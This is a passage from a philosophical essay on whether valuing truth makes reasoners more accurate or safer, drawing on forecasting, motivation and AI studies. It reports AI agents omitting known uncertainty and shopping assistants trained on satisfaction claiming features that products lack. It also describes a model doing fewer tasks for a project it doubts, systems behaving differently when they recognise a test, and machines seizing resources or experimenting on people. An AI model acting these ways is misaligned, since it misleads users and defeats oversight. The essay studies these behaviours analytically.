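Researchers can find out what one of Sorg's simulated birds valued by looking up its reward in the program, but psychologists have to ask people what they value or guess from what they do. Most research on whether good thinkers care about truth therefore compares people's answers to questionnaires with some measure of how well they think.

### Forecasters

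Forecasting world events requires accurate beliefs about many subjects, and the forecasts can eventually be checked. From 2011 to 2013, a research agency of the American intelligence services ran a forecasting tournament. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who had each made at least 30 forecasts. The group made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events, such as whether Moody's would downgrade Greece's debt by a certain date.

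The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, added up over all the possible outcomes. Someone who gave a 75 per cent chance to an event that then occurred scored

(1 − 0.75)² + (0 − 0.25)² = 0.125.

A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. Someone who always gave every possible outcome the same probability would have scored 0.53, and the participants averaged 0.30.

Before the tournament, participants completed three measures of open-mindedness. The first was a seven-item scale of "actively open-minded thinking", the tendency to weigh evidence without favouring one's own prior beliefs. The second measured how much people dislike leaving questions unsettled. On the third, people placed themselves between a "hedgehog", who explains as much as possible with one big idea, and a "fox", who uses many small ones. Only the first correlated significantly with accuracy, and the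 correlation was weak. The table compares this correlation with those for some other measures. The last column converts each correlation into a percentage, assuming that scores follow a bell curve. A measure unrelated to accuracy would be at 50%.

| Measure | Correlation with accuracy | Share of the top half on this measure who are also in the more accurate half |
|---|---|---|
| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.10 | 53% |
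| Intelligence | 0.22 | 57% |
| Political knowledge | 0.22 | 57% |
| Time spent deliberating | 0.30 | 60% |
| How often the person updated a forecast | 0.49 | 66% |

The correlation for open-mindedness is probably too low. The scale was short and rather unreliable, and correcting for measurement error would raise the correlation to about 0.13. The participants also all had at least a bachelor's degree and averaged 5.9 out of 7 on the scale, so there were few closed-minded people to compare with the rest. Even so, if accurate forecasting required this kind of open-mindedness, it would be strange for so many good forecasters to score in the lower half on it.

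Participants who scored high on open-mindedness also updated their forecasts barely more often than the others, with a correlation of only 0.05. Such a weak link makes it doubtful how much a questionnaire about willingness to change one's mind reveals about people's thinking. Frequent updating isn't the same as fairness to opposing evidence, though, since some people may just have been following the news.

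Updating forecasts frequently was closely related to accuracy because later forecasts can draw on more information. When Mellers and colleagues counted only each person's first forecast on a question, the relation disappeared. Frequent updaters gained by returning to questions, which takes effort, so something must have motivated them to do it.

That motive wasn't money, at least not directly, since participants received $150 for the first year and $250 for the second if they forecast on at least 25 questions, however accurate they were. Some may have loved truth, but leaderboards also showed the best scores, so Ross's Clement, who investigates to win recognition and beat his rivals, would have had good reason to keep updating his forecasts.

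The tournament also included experiments in which Mellers and colleagues randomly assigned some people to training in probabilistic reasoning and some to teams. Training correlated with accuracy at 0.17 and teamwork at 0.30. Because the assignment was random, these results are good evidence that training and teamwork improve forecasts. The training taught skills, such as looking for comparable past cases and averaging several estimates. Teamwork may have helped partly by motivating people, but Mellers and colleagues suggest that members wanted to do well for their group, which isn't love of truth either.

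### Curious students and one-sided reasoners

Some questionnaires come closer to measuring whether people value thinking for its own sake. One such measure is typical intellectual engagement, or how much people enjoy and seek out demanding intellectual activity. *The Hungry Mind* (Sophie von Stumm, Benedikt Hell and Tomas Chamorro-Premuzic, 2011) used this measure and combined correlations from many earlier studies to see what predicts academic performance. Intelligence was the best single predictor, but intellectual engagement and conscientiousness each added to the prediction, and together these two traits predicted about as much as intelligence did.

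This is better evidence for responsibilists than the forecasting study, since the students who enjoyed thinking did better than expected from their intelligence alone. But people can enjoy hard thought without valuing truth. A chess enthusiast, for example, may have no interest in how the world works. Students may also come to enjoy a subject because they are good at it. Conscientious students did well too, which fits Crerar's claim that a person can work hard at learning because she is determined to be a good student.

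Intelligence seems to do little to make people fair to the other side of an argument. For *Natural myside bias is independent of cognitive ability* (2007), Keith Stanovich and Richard West asked 1,484 university students to judge factual claims that bore on their own lives. Smokers and non-smokers, for example, judged a claim about smoking. Each group tended to favour its own side, and the gap between groups was about as large among the more able students as among the less able. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), a review written with Maggie Toplak, they found that intelligence was also only weakly related to this bias in many other kinds of experiment.

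In the 2007 experiments, students who described themselves on questionnaires as open to other views were not much fairer than other students when a claim concerned them. This counts against a conclusion a responsibilist might draw, that fairness must come from character because it doesn't come from intelligence.

The results suggest that, at least in people, higher intelligence doesn't automatically bring the open-mindedness that responsibilists admire. They also mean that many people who do well on intelligence tests aren't capable reasoners in the full sense, because they can't be trusted on subjects where they have a stake.

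### Cadets at West Point

Unlike these studies, *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets* (Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) compared people who wanted an activity's own results with people who wanted something else from it. It studied cadets at the United States Military Academy, who commit to four years of education and five of service as an officer. According to *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* (Schwartz and Wrzesniewski, 2019), the study followed 10,238 cadets from ten entering classes for up to 14 years. The Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation* instead gives 11,320 cadets from nine classes.

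Around the time they arrived, cadets rated how strongly various motives had led them to enrol. The researchers classed some motives as internal, such as wanting to become a military leader and serve the country, and others as instrumental, such as wanting better career opportunities later. Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to graduate and become officers, to qualify for early promotion, and to stay in the army after their five years of service. This advantage was smaller on all three outcomes for cadets who also had stronger instrumental motives.

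Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Do you love what you do really* (2014), a blog post written for law firms, reproduces the study's graph for becoming an officer, which gives some idea of the size of the effect. According to the post, cadets with very weak internal and instrumental motives had about an even chance of becoming officers. Among cadets with strong instrumental motives, those with the strongest internal motives did no better, statistically, than those with the weakest. The post should be read with caution because it explains statistical significance incorrectly. Probably few cadets were extreme on both kinds of motive, so the graph is least certain at the ends of its lines.

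Some of the outcomes are poor measures of performance. A cadet who enrolled to improve his later career may leave the army after five years because he has achieved that goal. Early promotion is a better measure because it depends on superiors' ratings. The researchers also couldn't assign motives at random, so cadets with different motives may have differed in other ways.

The study has a more basic limitation as evidence about love of truth, because someone can have an internal motive without valuing its goal for its own sake. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski define an internal motive as one whose goal is closely tied to the activity. A gardener with an internal motive wants a beautiful garden and wouldn't hire someone else to grow it. A teacher with an internal motive wants her pupils to learn, and would keep teaching well even if her school rewarded her only for test scores. Crerar's surveyor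 wants her surveys to be right but doesn't value truth for its own sake, and she too is internally motivated by this definition.

If the West Point results carry over to inquiry, they suggest that people do better when they want to get the job right than when they mainly want what the job brings them. That would be a reason to prefer the surveyor to someone who works only for the salary, but not to prefer a lover of truth to the surveyor.

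Schwartz and Wrzesniewski also expect internal motives to help most in work that calls for judgement, because nobody can specify in advance everything a worker should do. Pay may be enough for simple, repetitive tasks that a manager can easily check, as in Adam Smith's pin factory. Inquiry usually calls for judgement, although Kitcher's credit-seeking scientists show that rewards can also direct it well when people can check the answers.

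Whether one motive usually weakens another is less clear. In a well-known 1973 experiment, nursery-school children who received awards for drawing lost some of their interest in it. But Schwartz and Wrzesniewski acknowledge that other researchers question how reliable such effects are. They also cite a review of forty years of studies, which found that rewards can improve performance even when people already enjoy the task. The effect may also be limited to people. The simulated bird caught far more worms when it was rewarded for both food and novelty than when it was rewarded only for food.

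### What questionnaires leave out

People who recognize their own fallibility ought to make fewer confident mistakes. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, Mahjabin and Baten (2026) cite earlier research linking intellectual humility with more accurate judgement and forecasting, and test whether people can become humbler. They randomly assigned 400 people to a conversation with a language model about intellectual humility or an equally long conversation about something else. In the first group, the model explained the idea and asked people to apply it to situations from their own lives.

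Participants rated their own humility on a seven-point scale before and after the conversation. The average rose by 0.26 points in the first group and by 0.07 in the second. The difference of 0.19 points was just under half a standard deviation and was the same size two weeks later. In the first group, 14.5 per cent of people improved by more than measurement error could easily explain, compared with 4.5 per cent in the second.

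These results include no accuracy test, so they don't show that the first group reasoned better afterwards. The conversation also taught people what intellectual humility is and why it is good, so some may have become humbler while others may only have learned how a humble person would answer. Two weeks is too long for a very brief change of mood to explain the results, but people can remember the right answers for that long.

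Self-ratings of humility can be misleading. An arrogant person may give himself a high score, while a humble one may give herself a low score because she has noticed how often she dismisses criticism. A study would be more convincing if it compared people's ratings with their behaviour, for example by recording whether they corrected a mistake when someone pointed it out.

Honest answers can also fail to reveal a person's motive. Both of the geologists from the beginning could truthfully agree that people should consider evidence against their beliefs. They would get the same score on a questionnaire about good habits, although only one of them values knowledge for its own sake.

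Researchers could instead ask people whether they would still want to know something if it made no difference to the rest of their lives. The answers would be some evidence of whether people value truth for its own sake, and probably better evidence than their grades or forecasts. But love of truth sounds admirable, so people may claim more of it than they have. They can also be wrong about their own motives, as Tanesini thinks Galileo was when he dismissed his critics.

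A perfect measure of love of truth wouldn't by itself settle the functional claim. If people who love truth were more accurate, that love might have improved their reasoning, or good teachers might have given them both the love and the skill. An experiment could separate these possibilities by increasing some people's love of truth without teaching them new methods, but it is hard to see how to do this.

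### Accurate and overconfident machines

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs tournaments for AI bots. To do well in one, a bot has to form accurate beliefs, or something that works like beliefs, about many subjects. But we can't tell from its score whether it values truth for its own sake, because a bot that wanted only a high score would have as much reason to be accurate as one that wanted to know what would happen.

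*Accurate but Not Humble* (Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether accurate AI agents are also humble. AI agents are language models connected to software that lets them search the web or run code. The study compared five agents, including Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenHands with GPT-5. Stronger models have since come out.

In some tests, Sun and colleagues gave the agent two passages with contradictory answers to a question. In others, they gave it a long research task, using questions on which the model had started with a confident but false belief. They checked whether the agent noticed the conflict while working, took a further step to resolve it, and told the user about any remaining uncertainty. They measured the last behaviour only where the agent's final answer was wrong.

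Agents admitted uncertainty in their wrong answers less often where their accuracy was higher. The rate fell from about 38 per cent in combinations of agent and test with low accuracy to under 10 per cent in those with high accuracy. Some accurate agents were good at noticing conflicts. On one set of difficult search tasks, Claude Code scored 90 out of 100 on a measure that penalizes both missed conflicts and false alarms, but its wrong answers often didn't mention the uncertainty.

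Part of this pattern could arise without any lack of humility. A weak agent makes many mistakes on questions where it clearly doesn't know the answer. A strong agent gets those questions right and may go wrong mainly where it has found a convincing but false source, so it has less doubt to report. But this can't fully explain cases where the agent noticed a conflict and left it out of its answer. The sample is also small, and because each agent combined a particular model with particular software, Sun and colleagues couldn't tell which was responsible.

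They then added a short instruction telling the agents to consider other readings of the evidence and to name unresolved conflicts. On one set of research questions, the share of wrong answers in which GPT-5 admitted uncertainty rose from 1.6 to 60.7 per cent, and Claude Code's share rose from 13.9 to 60.8 per cent. But GPT-5's accuracy fell from 30.1 to 23.2 per cent. The models could evidently express doubt, but usually did so only when asked.

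Sun and colleagues suggest that ordinary training and testing may discourage it. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs w points and "I don't know" earns nothing. An agent that wants only points should answer when its probability p of being right satisfies

p − (1 − p)w > 0, or p > w/(1 + w).

On a test that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for no answer, an agent trying to maximise its score should always guess if there is no penalty for wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50 per cent sure, and if a wrong answer loses 3 points, only when it is more than 75 per cent sure. The same agent would therefore look arrogant under one marking scheme and humble under another, even though it values truth equally under both.

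*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling 2025) gives the example of a model that is 70 per cent confident in each of its answers to fifty trivia questions and gets exactly 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but it states every answer without any sign of doubt, so users who trust it are wrong 30 per cent of the time. The model resembles a weather forecaster who keeps quiet about her weakness with fog because her employer pays her to sound confident. If humility includes admitting one's limits to others, as Whitcomb and colleagues think, the model isn't humble, even though its internal confidence is accurate.

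### Telling customers what they want to hear

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech that is indifferent to truth. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care what it is. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure this indifference in language models with an index,

BI = 1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between how probable the model considers each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. The index is close to 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, and close to 1 if they have nothing to do with them.

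Suppose a shopping assistant gives four products probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being waterproof. If it says that only the first two are waterproof, r is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it says that all but the third are waterproof, r falls to 0.49 and the index rises to 0.51. If it says that only the last two are waterproof, r is −0.99 and the index is 0.01 again. A consistent liar thus gets the same score as an honest assistant, as Frankfurt's definition requires, so a low score is no sign of honesty, let alone love of truth.

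Liang and colleagues tested shopping assistants before and after training that rewarded them for satisfying customers. In each test, a customer wanted a particular feature, and the researchers controlled the assistant's information about whether the cheapest product had it. The table shows their results for Llama-3-8b, a small model.

| What the assistant knew about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before training | Claimed the product had it, after training |
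|---|---|---|
| The product had it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

After training, the index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. More than 80 per cent of the trained assistant's answers received the top rating for satisfaction. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

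That conclusion depends on how the researchers measured belief. They asked the model a multiple-choice question about the feature and recorded the probability it gave each answer. Arguably, this shows only how the model would answer in a different situation. Still, the model's responses changed with how the researchers asked, so the information had not disappeared.

The assistant is somewhat like Pritchard's lawyer, who cares whether her statements are true only where it helps her case. But the lawyer needs accurate beliefs to win, while the assistant needed them much less because its training rewarded customers' immediate satisfaction. A shopkeeper who depends on returning customers has a practical reason to tell them the truth about the goods. The experiment therefore shows that a practical goal can make a reasoner indifferent to truth if the goal is easier to achieve without it, not that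 practical goals do so in general.

Honesty concerns what a model tells other people. Someone can care a great deal about knowing the truth and still mislead customers, or never lie and yet be quite incurious, so measurements of honesty are at best indirect evidence about love of truth.

Liang and colleagues also asked several larger models to write out their reasoning before answering, but this didn't reliably make them more truthful. In GPT-4o-mini, empty rhetoric rose by 20.9 percentage points and true but misleading statements by 11.5. Another language model rated the answers. Its ratings usually matched those of the majority of human raters, but the human raters often disagreed about what counted as bullshit, so these figures are less certain than the ones for false claims about products.

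DeVilling argues that indifference to truth is part of how developers train models, because models learn from human ratings that reward fluent and helpful answers. This seems too strong, since raters reward whatever they notice, and a rater who checked the facts would reward accuracy. But when nobody can easily check an answer, training on ratings does little to favor correct answers.

### Effort and ethical doubts

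A model's practical commitments may also affect how well it thinks. For example, a model with ethical doubts about a research project might complete fewer coding tasks for that project than for one it has no doubts about, even when the tasks are equally hard.

If the doubts cause the difference, the model's practical commitments influence how much of its ability it uses. Similarly, an engineer who disapproves of a project may work on it half-heartedly. This possibility makes it harder to draw conclusions about love of truth from performance, because a model that does badly may be unable to do better, may not care about the answer, or may care more about something else.

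### Why behaviour doesn't settle what a system values

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) define an epistemic AI agent by its behavior. It pursues goals such as acquiring knowledge and avoiding error without sustained human input, and its actions shape what people know. They add that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, as long as it tracks truth reliably. The definition is sensible for people deciding whether to rely on such systems, but a system that searched all night for an answer would meet it whether it valued the answer for its own sake or only as a means of completing its task.

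To separate these possibilities, researchers could look for cases where knowledge has no practical use. They might tell an AI system that its work is finished and offer it leftover computing time to investigate a question that affects nothing. Declining wouldn't prove that the system places no final value on truth, because the question may be as dull as Sosa's telephone book. If the system investigates, it may value the answer for its own sake, or it may expect people to approve of its curiosity.

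The difficulty is quite general. Suppose one system scores its plans by G + λE, as before, where E is the knowledge gained. Another gives no weight to knowledge itself and uses G + λA, where A is the approval it expects. If approval rises exactly in step with knowledge, both systems will always make the same choices. Researchers can separate them by offering knowledge that nobody will approve of, or approval for learning nothing. But these tests address only the approval explanation, and there may be others that nobody has thought of. A system that recognizes the test may also behave as it thinks the researchers want.

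Tests of this kind can also change a person's motives, as Schwartz and Wrzesniewski explain with the example of a teacher. If her school offers a bonus for high test scores and the scores go up, the bonus may have given her a new motive or weakened an old one, so the increase doesn't show that she was working for money before. AI systems are easier to study than people in this respect, because researchers can run the same model many times from the same starting point and change its incentives in one run without affecting the others.

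Researchers can also look inside the model. If they found a part that reliably distinguished true statements from false ones, that would show that the model tracks truth, but not that it values truth. They would also need to find out what the model uses this information for, and whether it would still seek the information without that use. Knowing how developers trained the model is of limited help, because a model doesn't necessarily value what its training rewarded. An assistant trained on customers' ratings may value their satisfaction, or it may only have picked up a habit of agreeing with them.

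## Whether valuing truth restrains practical goals

If researchers overcame these difficulties and established that a very capable reasoner values truth for its own sake, people worried about its other goals would still want to know whether valuing truth made it safer.

Take an agent that runs a drug company and wants profit, but also values knowledge. It scores each plan by

G + wK,

where G is the profit, K is the knowledge the plan yields and w is the weight the agent gives to knowledge (the λ of the earlier formula). It has a new medicine and three plans. Under plan X it sells the medicine at once. Under plan Y it first runs a trial on volunteers who know the risks. Under plan Z it runs the trial on patients who don't know they are taking part, and leaves half of them untreated to see how the disease develops.

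| Plan | Profit | Knowledge | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.2 | Score if w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X: sell at once | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Y: honest trial | 95 | 20 | 97 | 99 | 105 |
| Z: secret trial | 95 | 40 | 99 | 103 | 115 |

If the agent could choose only X or Y, it would run the honest trial once w exceeded 0.25, because 20w would then exceed the 5 units of profit it gave up. But Z beats Y at any w above zero, and it beats X once w exceeds 0.125. With all three options, the agent therefore never runs the honest trial. It sells an untested medicine if it cares little about knowledge and experiments on people in secret if it cares more.

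Harmful experiments aren't always the most informative ones. Volunteers who trust their doctors may describe their symptoms more honestly than patients who suspect that something is wrong. If an honest trial taught the agent more, the agent would choose it, but it would be treating the patients well only because they gave it better information.

To protect its patients more reliably, the agent would have to care about not harming them. Suppose it also subtracts h units for each unit of harm, and Z does 10 units more harm than Y. The agent then prefers Y to Z only if 10h > 20w, so h must be more than twice w. An agent that values truth more must therefore also care more about its patients to treat them decently.

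Love of truth protects some things. An agent that wants a forest's land for farming may leave the trees standing while it studies the beetles in them. Suppose farming would bring it 1 unit a year, w is 1, and it learns 8 units' worth from the forest in the first year, then half as much each year as the year before. It will wait three years, be indifferent about waiting a fourth, and then cut the forest down. It could cut sooner if it found a way to record the beetles' genes and behaviour.

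### A rule against self-deception

Someone who treats truth as a fixed rule won't deceive herself for any gain. She has to turn down a hypnotist who offers her a library card if she lets him make her believe that the earth is hollow. A general who follows the rule can't inspire his troops by first deceiving himself into thinking they will win. He has to inspire them another way, but he can still invade. The rule excludes plans that depend on the agent's own false beliefs, and there are few goals that nobody could reach without such a plan. The main exceptions are goals about belief itself, such as a widower's wish to go on thinking that his marriage was happy.

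The rule should matter more to people who need lies to live with what they do. The psychologist Albert Bandura described how ordinary people do things they would normally condemn. They give the act a softer name, play down the damage, blame the victims or see them as less than human. A factory owner who poisons a river may tell himself that the fish were dying anyway. Without that excuse, he would have to stop, or at least feel guilty.

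This is probably the most important way in which love of truth restrains people. But it restrains the factory owner only because he already cares about the river. A man who never cared about fish has nothing to hide from himself, and can poison the river knowing exactly how many will die. Honesty with oneself can reveal a concern that self-deception was hiding, but it doesn't create the concern.

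A rule against deceiving other people would exclude much more, including most frauds, but it doesn't follow from wanting to have true beliefs oneself. A poisoner, for example, needs accurate beliefs about the dose but also needs the victim to believe wrongly that the soup is safe. Even someone who never lied could commit robbery openly.

### Listening to other people's reasons

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce held that a true belief is one that would stand up to evidence and argument however far people took their inquiries. Cheryl Misak, in *Truth, Politics, Morality* (2000), and Robert Talisse, in *A Pragmatist Philosophy of Democracy* (2007), drew a political conclusion from this idea. They begin with the fact that anyone who believes something takes it to be true. On Peirce's account, she thereby commits herself to its surviving all the relevant reasons and evidence. Other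 people have experiences and arguments that she lacks, so she is committed to hearing them and to letting them speak freely enough to tell her where she is wrong. Talisse concludes that people can meet these commitments only in a democracy.

Misak wanted an answer to opponents such as Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who joined the Nazi party. Schmitt thought that politics rests on the distinction between friends and enemies, and that a people may get rid of those who threaten its unity. Telling such a person that everyone deserves respect is no use, because he denies it. But Schmitt thought his own views were true, so Misak held that he had to take into account the experience of the people he wanted to exclude.

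The argument is ingenious because it starts from something that nobody can easily give up. As it stands, it shows only what a believer is committed to, and people often ignore their commitments. But an agent that loves truth should also want to act on the argument's conclusion. It has a motive to ask people what they know and to make sure they aren't too frightened to answer, because rulers who punish critics soon hear only flattery.

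However, an agent can use people as informants without caring what happens to them. Otto Ohlendorf ran the office of the SS security service that compiled secret reports on what Germans thought of the war and the government. The reports were so frank that Joseph Goebbels complained they were defeatist. In 1941 and 1942 Ohlendorf also commanded a unit that, by his own later testimony, murdered about 90,000 people in the southern Soviet Union, most of them Jews.

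Misak could fairly reply that Ohlendorf listened to the wrong people. His reasons for murder included false beliefs about Jews, and he never tested those beliefs against what Jews could have told him. When cruelty depends on false beliefs about its victims, the Peircean argument gives a lover of truth a good reason to doubt what she is doing.

But not all harmful goals depend on such beliefs. A machine with the goal of turning people's atoms into paperclips doesn't have to believe that they deserve to die. It believes that their blood contains iron, which is true, so they can't refute it. It could consider every objection carefully, agree that being turned into paperclips would be terrible for them, and still do it. Whether open-mindedness would also lead it to question its goal is a separate issue.

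### Are intellectual virtues moral virtues?

The discussion so far has considered love of truth apart from other virtues, but someone might object that it never exists apart from them. If a good mind and a good character are the same thing, anyone with all the intellectual virtues will also treat people well.

Zagzebski comes closest to this view. Aristotle separated virtues of thought from virtues of character, and she thinks none of the usual ways of separating them works. People learn both kinds by practice and imitation. Both involve managing feelings, since envy can spoil an inquiry as well as a friendship. Patience and courage seem to be the same qualities in a laboratory as anywhere else. Some moral virtues even require intellectual ones. An honest person says what she thinks, but she must also take care to find out whether it is true.

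The physicist and historian Pierre Duhem made a similar claim about science. According to Ratti's *Unity of Virtues and the Practice of Science*, Duhem thought that the pursuit of truth requires moral qualities as well as ability, including rectitude, probity and detachment from all interests and passions. These qualities wouldn't necessarily make a scientist kind. Rectitude and probity would stop her from faking a result, but detachment from the passions might rid her of pity as well as vanity.

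Milena Ivanova and Cedric Paternotte, whom Ratti discusses, doubt that successful scientists need even these qualities. In the 1860s Louis Pasteur publicly dismissed experiments that seemed to show life can arise without parents. His notebooks reveal that he had obtained some similar results himself but did not report them. He was also more convinced of his germ theory than his evidence justified. He turned out to be right, and Ivanova and Paternotte conclude that his vices helped him defeat a false theory.

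Ratti answers that one vice doesn't make a person wholly vicious. Thomas Aquinas allowed for imperfect virtues, which incline a person towards some good and can exist alongside vices. Watson and Crick allegedly used Rosalind Franklin's data without her permission. Yet when George Gamow, a physicist from outside their field, wrote to suggest that the link between DNA and amino acids was a kind of code, they took the idea seriously, although his own solution was wrong. This may be a good defence of Watson and Crick's open-mindedness, but if a person can be open-minded and still treat a colleague badly, open-mindedness does little to protect colleagues.

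A philosopher could define perfect virtues so that they come only as a set, and anyone perfectly open-minded would also be just and kind. Under that definition, a capable lover of truth who was unkind would count as imperfectly open-minded, but the definition wouldn't make her any kinder.

Iris Murdoch, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), draws another connection between seeing truly and being good. She describes a mother who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds his wife noisy and common. The mother behaves perfectly toward her throughout. But she suspects herself of snobbery and jealousy, looks again, and gradually comes to see the younger woman as spontaneous and delightfully youthful. Murdoch calls this just and loving way of looking "attention". She thinks scholarship trains people in something similar. Anyone who learns Russian has to respect a structure that exists independently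 of her, and can't make progress by pretending to know what she doesn't.

Murdoch is surely right that contempt makes people miss things. But the attention she describes includes love from the start, so we should expect it to make people kinder. A con artist also studies people closely and may see them very accurately. Murdoch didn't think scholarship was enough. She said that a scholar who is also a good person knows the subject's proper place in life as a whole, and that the understanding that leads a scientist to give up a line of research is superior to scientific understanding.

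A more technical argument concerns whether epistemic value is real value at all. Sosa and others place it in a separate domain, like the standards of chess or espionage. A spying operation is good as espionage if it secretly obtains confidential information, whether or not anyone should be spying. Similarly, a belief could be good as a belief without being good for anything or anyone. Pritchard has accepted this separateness, but he also proposes to identify what has epistemic value by asking what an intellectually virtuous person values.

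Sjölin Wirling (2024), in *No Virtuous Insulation*, argues that philosophers who start from virtue can't treat epistemic value as a separate kind of value. Her example is Alison Zweistein, an astrophysicist who does brilliant and careful work because she has dreamed since childhood of winning a Nobel Prize. If intellectual virtue is only excellence at inquiry, Alison has it, and studying what she values for its own sake will lead us to glory instead of truth. If it is real virtue, which makes someone a better person, Alison may lack it. But real virtue is love of what is really good, so the things that virtuous inquirers love must have real value too.

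Her argument seems sound, but it shows only that if real virtue includes a love of truth, truth is really good. It doesn't follow that whoever loves truth also loves other good things, any more than a person who loves music must love children, so the argument doesn't connect intellectual to moral goodness as Zagzebski wanted. Sjölin Wirling allows that admirable attitudes to inquiry may not be enough to make someone a good person, and that the rest of the person's conduct can outweigh them. An agent that loved truth *because* it was good might also love whatever else was good, but then a general concern for goodness would be restraining it, and its love of truth would be one result of that concern.

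Julia Driver, in *The Conflation of Moral and Epistemic Virtue* (2003), distinguishes moral from intellectual virtues by what makes them valuable. On her view, moral virtues are valuable mainly because they produce good for other people, and intellectual virtues mainly because they produce true beliefs. A trait such as a doctor's carefulness may do both, but one kind of value doesn't guarantee the other.

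Baehr distinguishes intellectual virtues from moral ones by what the virtuous person cares about. He allows that intellectual virtues are moral in a broad sense, since caring about truth is part of being an admirable person. In a narrower sense, moral virtue means concern for the good of others, which most intellectual virtues don't include. A teacher who works hard to explain things has both concerns, because she wants other people to understand. A hermit who works on number theory may care only about truth. If Zagzebski's view is true in the broad sense, it gives other people no particular reason to feel safe around the hermit.

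### Cruel research

The French physiologist Claude Bernard experimented on living animals and discovered how the liver stores and releases sugar. In 1865 he wrote that a physiologist absorbed in a scientific idea no longer hears the animals' cries or sees their blood. His wife, who objected to the experiments, eventually left him.

Bernard also thought a doctor must never do an experiment on a person that could only harm them, however useful it might be to science. There is no reason to think he was less curious about people than about dogs. He rejected such experiments on people because of a moral rule about how doctors may treat them.

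Other researchers had no such rule, or ignored it. From 1932 to 1972 the United States Public Health Service observed about 400 Black men with syphilis in Alabama. Its doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure. The study was much like the drug company's plan Z. John Heller, who directed the service's venereal disease division in the 1940s, later said that some of those involved were following orders and others were working for the glory of science. Both are practical motives, so his account is poor evidence that anyone involved loved truth for its own sake. But nothing suggests that more curiosity about syphilis would have made the doctors stop.

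A responsibilist might answer that cruel research is usually bad research. The Alabama study supports this, because many of the men received some treatment, which spoiled the study as a record of untreated disease. Researchers willing to abuse their subjects may also be careless in other ways.

Harlow's work is harder to dismiss. After studying monkeys that solved puzzles without a reward, he took newborn monkeys away from their mothers. He found that they clung to a cloth dummy even when a wire one had the milk, which helped persuade psychologists that infants need comfort as well as food. He also raised some infants in complete isolation for up to a year, and they came out severely disturbed. Harlow didn't overlook the animals' suffering, because he was measuring it. This weakens a reply Dolin might make, that a better-ordered love of truth, one that took in everything significant, would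 have included their suffering.

Conscience, colleagues and limited budgets can restrain human scientists. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom imagines a machine with none of these restraints, whose only goal is to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The machine turns the solar system, including the bodies of the people who wanted the answer, into computers to work on the problem.

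In November 2026 AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis without using up the solar system. That settled the original question, but the danger remains because many other problems are unsolved. A machine might also keep going after it had found a proof. If it assigned a one-in-a-billion chance to the proof containing a mistake, and had no other goal, it would still have a reason to use up another planet on checking. Bostrom makes the same point about a machine whose goal is to make exactly a million paperclips, which could go on recounting them forever.

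### A machine that finds people interesting

The Riemann machine is interested in a single question, which has nothing to do with people. A machine that was curious about everything might be safer, because it would be curious about people too. Elon Musk proposed this in July 2023, when he introduced his AI company, xAI. He said that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking" (Fortune, 2023). He thought that such an AI would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as the Earth is more interesting than Mars. He also preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

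By late 2025 the formula had grown to "truth, beauty, and curiosity", according to ThePrint. Musk gave the fullest version in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that nothing can understand the universe unless it exists, is curious and avoids delusion. He concluded that an AI with the mission of understanding the universe would want intelligence to spread and survive, and would want to see what becomes of humanity. Musk doesn't expect people to stay in control of machines far more intelligent than they are, so he is relying on what the machines will value. He described his argument as a matter of probabilities and the mission as the best goal he could think of.

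Patel asked why an AI would not find other things more interesting than people, such as whatever it could make out of them. Musk answered that an AI that destroyed humanity would gain only a few more robots or solar panels, much like those it already had, and would lose all the information that humanity contains.

This argument is stronger than it may look. The Earth receives only about one part in two billion of the sun's light. If an AI already used the rest, people would be worth the light they took up even if they supplied only a tiny share of what it hoped to learn. In its early years, however, the AI would have no access to the rest. All its power stations and factories would be on the Earth, where people would be using most of the land and electricity. It would therefore give up the most by leaving people alone just when it first became able to push them aside.

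Musk also compares only two futures, one with people and one without, but an AI that was curious about people would have many other options. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this curiosity usually harms the flies. The AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations that use few resources. It might find that the most complex thing about us is how our fingerprints form, and grow a trillion fingers in vats.

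Even if it started by studying happy people, it would eventually have learned most of what it could from them, and the same would be true of the forest with the beetles. Alexander notes that scientists have sometimes built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, and then gone back to experiments such as timing how long rats swim before they drown.

Musk could reply that an AI that wanted to see how humanity would develop by itself would have to leave at least one population undisturbed, as biologists do with some islands. That is a fair point against the tanks and the vats, but biologists who want to observe an undisturbed population don't feed it when food runs short. In 2023, Musk also said he hoped for an age of plenty, but curiosity alone gives an AI no more reason to provide plenty than to watch a famine.

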